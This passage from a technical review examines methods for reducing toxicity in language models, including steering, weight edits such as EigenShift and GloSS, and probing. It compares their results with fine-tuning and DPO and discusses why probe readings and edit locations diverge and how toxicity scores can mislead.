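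The best middle layers were 23 in GPT-2 large, 16 in Llama-2-7B and 15 in Mistral-7B. They worked better than the last layer in GPT-2 and Llama, but in Mistral, layers 23 and 32 reduced toxicity slightly more than layer 15. The eye-tracking data only narrow the choice to a third of the layers, and a search on validation data then picks the layer. Wang and colleagues don't show that narrowing the search this way works better than searching all the layers or starting in the middle.

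The size of the benefit is also unclear, because the baseline was a model deliberately made more toxic. With single-layer steering, Llama-2 had an expected maximum toxicity (EMT) of 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the version with toxic fine-tuning at one layer. Waldis and colleagues found an EMT of 0.63 for ordinary Llama-2 on toxic prompts, so the steered model may be little better than the unmodified one, though the comparison is rough because the prompts differ. The method also needs the toxic copy's vectors at every step of generation, a considerable overhead that projection removal avoids.

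### Comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting

Of these studies, *GloSS over Toxicity* has the most direct comparison with fine-tuning. Duan and colleagues trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on safe text and, separately, with DPO. They also tested ProFS.

| Toxicity score | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | ProFS | GloSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.480 | 0.398 | 0.363 | 0.268 | 0.208 |
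| GPT-J-6B | 0.453 | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.374 | 0.283 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.465 | 0.434 | 0.453 | 0.435 | 0.352 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.425 | 0.417 | 0.364 | 0.304 | 0.271 |

The GloSS researchers conclude that methods based on a model's internal mechanisms outperform traditional fine-tuning, but they trained their DPO models on only 2,000 pairs, compared with more than 24,000 in the study by Lee and colleagues. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, DPO cut toxicity by about 62% in both GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B. In the GloSS experiments, DPO cut it by only 24% and 14%, while GloSS cut it by 57% and 36%. The set-ups differ, but GloSS seems to work better than DPO when data are scarce and may well work worse when data are plentiful.

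Singh and colleagues compared their method only with two other editing methods, EigenShift and ProFS (which they call DETOX). In Mistral-7B, toxicity was 31.39% with their method, 34.60% with EigenShift and 34.78% with ProFS. In GPT-2 medium, ProFS did better than their method, with toxicity of 24.49% against 53.93%. Adding their method to ProFS reduced toxicity further in the three larger models, but also raised perplexity. They didn't fine-tune any model to be less toxic, though one of the models they tested had already been fine-tuned as a chat assistant.

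Dong and colleagues compared DSCD with supervised fine-tuning and DPO on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests for harmful content. Each score is the percentage of responses that a classifier judged safe, averaged across several kinds of attack. These scores aren't comparable with toxicity scores on sentence completions.

| Average safe responses (%) | Original | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DSCD | Fine-tuning and DSCD |
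|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, uncensored chat version | 36.0 | 71.8 | 56.4 | 50.9 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 42.1 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 74.0 |

On the uncensored Llama model, DSCD was weaker than both kinds of training, although supervised fine-tuning also lowered the model's fluency score from 6.85 to 4.29. On Qwen, DSCD did slightly better than both. Combining DSCD with fine-tuning gave the best results on both models. On Llama-2-7B-chat, DINM, an earlier method that edits the weights of a toxic layer, produced 95.2% safe responses, compared with 65.9% for DSCD alone.

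Beniwal and Singh leave numerical comparisons with other methods to future work. In *CogSteer*, Wang and colleagues compare single-layer steering only with versions of their own method that change the last layer or all layers.

None of the five main studies tests whether telling the model to avoid offensive language would work as well. This is understandable for models such as GPT-2 that haven't learned to follow instructions. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct can follow them, and adding a sentence to the prompt is much easier than changing the hidden states. Duan and colleagues acknowledge the lack of prompt-based methods as a limitation of their evaluation.

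## Why reading toxicity does not amount to controlling it

Linear probes can predict a prompt's toxicity score from a model's hidden states fairly well, but changing those states has removed only part of the toxicity from models' output. This may be because models detect toxic text and produce it in different ways. Where researchers intervene and how they measure the result may also matter.

### Detecting toxic text and producing it

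Several detoxification methods look for "expert" neurons, which activate more on toxic text, and suppress them. Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, argue that this confuses detecting toxic text with producing it. A neuron may respond to an insult because it helps the model understand the insult. Suppressing that neuron could harm the model's comprehension without making the text it generates less toxic.

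They first tested how well single neurons detect toxicity. For each neuron, they took its highest activation across each text's tokens and computed the AUROC, the probability that a random toxic text gets a higher value than a random non-toxic one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1. Earlier work had counted any neuron above 0.5 as an expert. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons passed that threshold, but only 7.1% exceeded 0.55.

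Whole layers separated toxic from non-toxic texts somewhat better than single neurons did. The team sorted each layer's hidden states into two clusters, without using labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the toxic and non-toxic texts. The average AUROC on English comments from Jigsaw was 0.63, compared with 0.55 for single neurons. On Chinese social media posts, it was 0.61, compared with 0.57.

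If most neurons behaved almost randomly, as Shaik and colleagues conclude, about half would have an AUROC above 0.5, rather than a fifth. Most neurons were apparently less active on toxic text, and an AUROC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7, because reversing the neuron's sign turns one into the other. Text length might explain part of this. A neuron's maximum activation tends to be higher on longer texts, so AUROCs would tend to fall below 0.5 if the toxic comments were shorter. The clusters aren't strong detectors either, compared with the linear probe of Lee and colleagues, which classified 94% of held-out Jigsaw comments correctly.

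To target the production of toxic text, the team developed EigenShift, which edits only the unembedding matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into three parts:

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

Each column v_i of V is a direction in the last hidden state. The singular value σ_i in Σ sets how strongly that direction affects the logits, and U determines which tokens it favours. The team had the model continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used a classifier to find the toxic tokens. They then compared the hidden states just before toxic tokens with those before other tokens:

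Δ_i = average of v_i · h before toxic tokens − average of v_i · h before non-toxic tokens

EigenShift selects the directions with the highest Δ_i and multiplies their singular values by a factor α below 1.

In the three-word model ("kind", "rude" and "the"), the decomposition gives two directions. One is proportional to (1, 1) and raises all three logits equally, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The other is proportional to (−1, 1) and raises the logit of "rude" relative to that of "kind". Halving its singular value narrows the gap between these two logits, whichever is larger. In the state (1, 2), this lowers the probability of "rude" from 0.51 to 0.42, but in the state (3, 1), where "kind" leads, it raises that probability from 0.09 to 0.19.

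The selection step can also depend on an arbitrary choice of sign. The decomposition could just as well return (1, −1) as (−1, 1), and reversing a direction reverses the sign of Δ_i. Because the method ranks directions by Δ_i rather than by its absolute value, it can select a highly relevant direction with one sign but miss it with the other.

The table compares EigenShift with AURA, an earlier method that dampens expert neurons according to their AUROC. Each cell gives the toxicity rate, then the perplexity.

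| | Unmodified | AURA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 11.13%, 6.23 | 3.59%, 19.30 | 4.71%, 9.84 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 9.89%, 6.26 | 6.75%, 8.26 | 4.65%, 9.89 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74%, 8.99 | 2.91%, 10.29 | 3.24%, 9.33 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13%, 6.80 | 2.83%, 7.66 | 2.33%, 6.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80%, 22.14 | 8.10%, 20.64 | 8.01%, 21.97 |

EigenShift worked well on Falcon and MPT, where it hardly raised perplexity. In LLaMA-2 and Mistral, it cut toxicity by more than half but raised perplexity by 58%. Setting the expert neurons to zero eliminated toxicity in LLaMA-2 but raised perplexity to over 43,000. Shaik and colleagues attribute this rise in perplexity to suppressing detection. But nearly a fifth of Llama-3.1's neurons count as experts by the 0.5 criterion, and switching off that many neurons would probably ruin a model regardless of what they detect.

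The LLaMA-2 result also required removing 1,024 of the model's 4,096 output directions, too many to easily describe as a precise set of toxic choices. Removing 410 directions left toxicity at 9.21%, while weakening just five by a tenth gave 9.28%, with no change in perplexity. Such a small edit is unlikely to have caused the drop from 11.13%, so some of that drop is probably noise. Measured from 9.28%, the main edit reduced toxicity by about 49% rather than 58%. The paper reports no comparison with removing 1,024 random directions.

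Shaik and colleagues conclude that detection and generation occupy distinct subspaces, but their experiment doesn't test this, because EigenShift acts after the last hidden state. In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, such as LLaMA-2, the edit leaves the hidden states for any given text unchanged, so every probe gives the same reading as before. The edited models scored within three points of the originals on algebra, logical fallacies and US foreign policy, but the team didn't test them on recognising toxic text. The experiment does show that a model's toxicity can fall by about half while the readings from a probe on its hidden states stay the same.

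Information can also remain in a hidden state after the model has stopped using it. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of relations. When they replaced a relation's state just before use with its state from after use, accuracy at that step fell to 9.4%. Adding one general "not yet used" direction restored it to 93.8%. Since that direction didn't specify which relation to apply, the used state must still have contained this information. The model was tiny and the task artificial, but the result shows that a probe can find information that later steps ignore.

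In larger models, detecting and producing toxicity are probably only partly separate. Palit and colleagues could halve a toxicity probe's score without changing the next token, but they also found many features that affected both. When Yang and colleagues used a probe's direction to choose which neurons to change, the models became less toxic. A direction that detects toxicity is therefore a reasonable starting point for an intervention, though not necessarily the best one.

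### Where to read and where to edit

Even a method that locates information by intervening in the model can be a poor guide to where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed this for causal tracing, a method used to locate factual knowledge. Suppose a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy version but restores the original output of a few neighbouring MLP blocks. If the probability rises to 0.5, restoring those blocks has recovered (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the lost probability, which suggests that they hold much of the information about the fact.

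For 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly, they compared these tracing results with the success of ROME, a method that rewrites one MLP weight matrix to make the model give a new, false answer. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

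ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But the finding didn't depend on ROME. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, the tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation. One kind of edit erased a fact, which is closer to suppressing toxic output than inserting a new fact is.

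Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers have added to the residual stream. They still see some value in tracing, which helped show that the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) matters. ROME works better at that token than at others. Their experiments covered short factual prompts in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

More recent work has found a similar mismatch for directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why the best direction for a probe may be a poor one for steering. Steering adds a direction to the hidden states to change the output. Suppose toxic and neutral states differ on average by (1, 1), but states within each group vary more in the first coordinate, with a variance of 4 compared with 1 in the second. A good probe gives less weight to the noisier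 coordinate, and dividing each difference by its variance gives the direction (0.25, 1). But adding that direction to a state mostly changes the second coordinate, while the average toxic and neutral states differ equally in both.

They tested a range of directions between these two extremes on truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. The exact direction that steered best varied with the layer, the concept and the texts.

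The best layer for reading a concept can also differ from the best layer for steering it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. Probes read emotions best 7 to 10 layers away from where steering worked best. In Qwen2.5-Omni, probes did best at the last layer, but steering towards joy there raised an emotion classifier's score by 0.02, the same as steering in a random direction. Steering at an earlier layer raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55.

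The paper's headline figure, a 26-fold difference, compares four layers with one, while the difference between single layers was about sevenfold. Probe accuracy still partly predicted steering effect, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.55 across layers. Wang and colleagues also claim that steering works best between roughly half and three quarters of the way through any model. One of their three models, MiniCPM-o, barely responded to steering at four such layers, so its "best" layer is weak evidence for a general rule.

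Steering at several layers may help because the model can undo a change made at a single layer. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's weights at one layer changed the hidden state there, but the effect faded within a few layers and the output stayed the same. When a range of layers was steered, the effect persisted through to the output.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) challenges this pessimism most directly, finding that the logit lens predicts where steering works. For 24 concepts with two possible answers, he measured how often the lens ranked the correct next token first at each layer. Concepts where this rate peaked higher were easier to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For "continent", the rate peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the target answer's probability by 0.77 in Llama-3.1-8B. For whether a number was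 odd or even, the rate never rose above 0.05, and steering had almost no effect.

In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a nonlinear probe recovered the answers to factual questions more than 70% of the time, while the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect. Billa concludes that steering needs information in a form that the unembedding matrix can already use. This is plausible but partly true by definition, because adding a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to "Paris" should make "Paris" more likely. The tests covered only single-token answers, so the method may not help with abuse that contains no offensive word.

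### Why studies place toxicity at different depths

If the best layer for reading can differ from the best one for editing, it is less surprising that toxicity studies disagree about depth.

| Study | What it measured | Where it points |
|---|---|---|
| Waldis and colleagues | How well linear probes predict toxicity scores | First third of the layers |
| *Where Does Toxicity Live?* | Difference between average block outputs on toxic and neutral text | First few layers in TinyLlama and Qwen-2.5, layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B |
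| *CogSteer* | Toxicity after steering one layer | Middle third in GPT-2 and Llama-2, later in Mistral |
| Shaik and colleagues | How well two clusters of hidden states match toxicity labels | 60% to 80% of the way through |
| Duan and colleagues | Share of offensive words among the tokens decoded from MLP outputs | Layers 14 to 21 of 24 in GPT-2 medium |
| Dong and colleagues | Difference between the hidden states of safe and unsafe answers | Usually layer 28 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat |
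| Singh and colleagues | Toxicity after removing directions that favour toxic tokens | Last layer |
| Yang and colleagues | Toxicity after changing about half of the MLP neurons | All layers |

Waldis and colleagues and Shaik and colleagues both measured how readable toxicity is, and their results contrast most sharply. A linear probe learns from labels, so it can pick out a weak signal and ignore everything else in the hidden state, whereas clustering has no labels and finds whatever differences are largest. Toxicity could therefore be easy for a probe to find in the early layers, where individual words are still distinct, but become one of the main differences between texts only in later layers. One study also used mostly short web sentences, while the other used online comments or posts.

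Studies that decode directions into words can find toxicity only where the unembedding matrix gives sensible results, which usually excludes the early layers. Studies that measure the size of differences between hidden states can find larger differences in later layers even if toxicity accounts for the same share at every depth, because hidden states often become longer as layers add to them.

The best depth for an edit depends partly on how researchers found the direction. The directions that Singh and colleagues removed came from the last layer, and removing them worked best there. In Qwen2.5-Omni, however, steering towards joy failed at the last layer. Those directions came from average differences between emotional and neutral inputs and needed later layers to turn them into suitable words, but no layers remained.

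These results can all be correct even if toxicity has no single location in the model. A model might detect a slur in an early layer, combine it with the context in the middle layers and raise the logits of a hostile reply in the last layers. Testing this would require taking several of these measurements on the same model and texts, then intervening at each layer with directions fitted to it.

### Uneven steering and simpler alternatives

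An intervention that reduces toxicity on average can still fail on many prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs and sometimes pushed the model the wrong way. Suppose the responses to ten prompts each have a toxicity of 0.5, and an intervention lowers seven of them to 0.1 but raises the other three to 0.8. The average falls by 38%, to 0.31, even though three of the ten responses are now much more toxic.

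A more recent experiment suggests that some of this variation comes from how confident the model is in its answer. Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models factual questions and steered them towards saying that they didn't know. They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it did so in at least four. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points for uncertain errors, but only by 2 to 5 points for confident ones.

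Toxicity may behave the same way. In the three-word model, subtracting (0, 1) from the state (1, 2) lowers the probability of "rude" from 0.51 to 0.33. Subtracting the same vector from (1, 5) lowers it only from 0.87 to 0.79. Subtracting a larger vector would help in the second case but do more damage everywhere else. Steering at a fixed strength could therefore be least effective on prompts where toxic words are most likely, which is where a developer most wants it to work.

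The effect also depends on the concept. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the same four-layer procedure raised the emotion classifier's score by 0.55 for joy, 0.17 for anger and 0.10 for sadness. Success with one concept is therefore weak evidence that the method will work for another, such as hostility.

Even where steering works, a simpler method may work better. In AxBench (2025), Wu and colleagues compared ways of making Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept in their answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, AxBench also found that a trained probe and the difference in averages detected concepts equally well but had different effects when used as interventions.

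The 2026 experiments help explain where steering works and which directions to use, but they don't show whether it can beat a prompt. AxBench doesn't settle this for toxicity either, because it tests adding a concept, which is a different task from suppressing one. A user can also try to override an instruction to be polite with another instruction, but can't override an edit to the weights this way. Developers would need a direct comparison of steering and prompting on toxic and adversarial prompts.

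### What a lower toxicity score leaves out

Interventions can also lower a toxicity score without removing much harm. In an example that Shaik and colleagues count as a success, the unmodified model continued "The alleged ringleader of a" with text about men accused of raping a 15-year-old girl. With EigenShift, it wrote about men accused of "the assault of a 15-year-old girl". Both sentences read like a news report and neither attacks anyone. The edit made the report less specific, which could be worse for a reader who wants to know what happened.

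The reverse can happen with real abuse, as when Singh and colleagues' altered Mistral model replaced a vulgar insult with "full of it". Suppose a classifier flags 10 out of 100 continuations, of which seven are abusive and three are harmless reports or quotations that contain an offensive word. The classifier also misses five abusive continuations that contain no offensive words. An intervention then replaces the offensive words in eight of the flagged texts with milder ones, and the classifier flags only two. The measured toxicity rate has fallen by 80%, but if the rewording leaves the abusive texts hostile, all 12 abusive continuations remain.

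These numbers are invented, and real classifiers don't respond only to single words. But the word-sensitivity scores of Waldis and colleagues showed that single words matter more for profanity than for threats. An intervention that mainly removes offensive words can therefore greatly reduce overall toxicity while leaving threats largely unchanged.

Classifiers also disagree, as PolyGuard and LlamaGuard did in the Beniwal and Singh study, and this can affect how successful an intervention appears. In the emotion experiments, Wang and colleagues scored the steered texts with both a smaller emotion classifier and GPT-5.5, a large language model. The two sets of scores agreed closely for joy, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but the correlation was only 0.19 for anger, the closest of these emotions to toxicity. On GPT-5.5's scores, steering towards anger had an effect of just 0.02.

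Results for a single method can also vary with test conditions. EigenShift reduced toxicity in Mistral-7B by 53% in its developers' tests, but by only 31% when Singh and colleagues tested it. Singh and colleagues used toxic prompts, so the model started from a much higher toxicity rate, and other settings may also have differed.

A lower toxicity score is still useful evidence. Many developers want fewer slurs and swear words, and a classifier can detect these fairly well. Comparing two methods with the same prompts and classifier can also show which one removes more of them. But to claim a reduction in harm, researchers would need people to judge a sample of texts without knowing which model wrote them. The sample should include texts that the classifier scores as safe, because any remaining implied abuse would be among them.

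### Access and model size

A company that uses a commercial model through an online service usually has no access to the model's weights or hidden states, so it can only change the prompt or filter the output. The model's developer could apply an edit such as EigenShift before release, without adding computation when the model runs. If the original weights are public, though, anyone who wants toxic output can use those instead.

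Most toxicity experiments stop at about 8 billion parameters, but Shaik and colleagues also tested EigenShift on four larger models.

| | Toxicity, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 9.99%, 3.89% | 5.69, 7.83 |
| Falcon-30B | 11.10%, 4.39% | 7.29, 8.37 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 10.85%, 4.38% | 4.93, 4.99 |
| LLaMA-70B | 11.20%, 5.50% | 4.49, 4.70 |

Toxicity fell by 51% to 61%, about as much as in the smaller LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. The damage was often milder. Perplexity rose by 58% in the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, 38% in the one with 13 billion and 5% in the one with 70 billion. Larger models may tolerate the edit better, but if the team removed 1,024 directions each time, the edit also affected a smaller share of the hidden state's dimensions, falling from a quarter in the smallest model to an eighth in the largest. The results for larger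 models don't include AURA or any other method for comparison.

Some other evidence suggests that size helps. Billa tested 23 concepts on Pythia models of increasing size and could steer five of them in the smallest model (160 million parameters) and nine in the largest (6.9 billion). Most of that improvement appeared by 2.8 billion parameters, so it may not continue in much larger models.

Researchers might be able to find a toxic direction in a small model and transfer it to a larger one. Sadeghi and Becker tried this for truthfulness and sentiment between their three models, using a linear map fitted to both models' hidden states on neutral text. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. Fitting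 the map also requires the larger model's hidden states, so the approach doesn't help someone who can see only the output.
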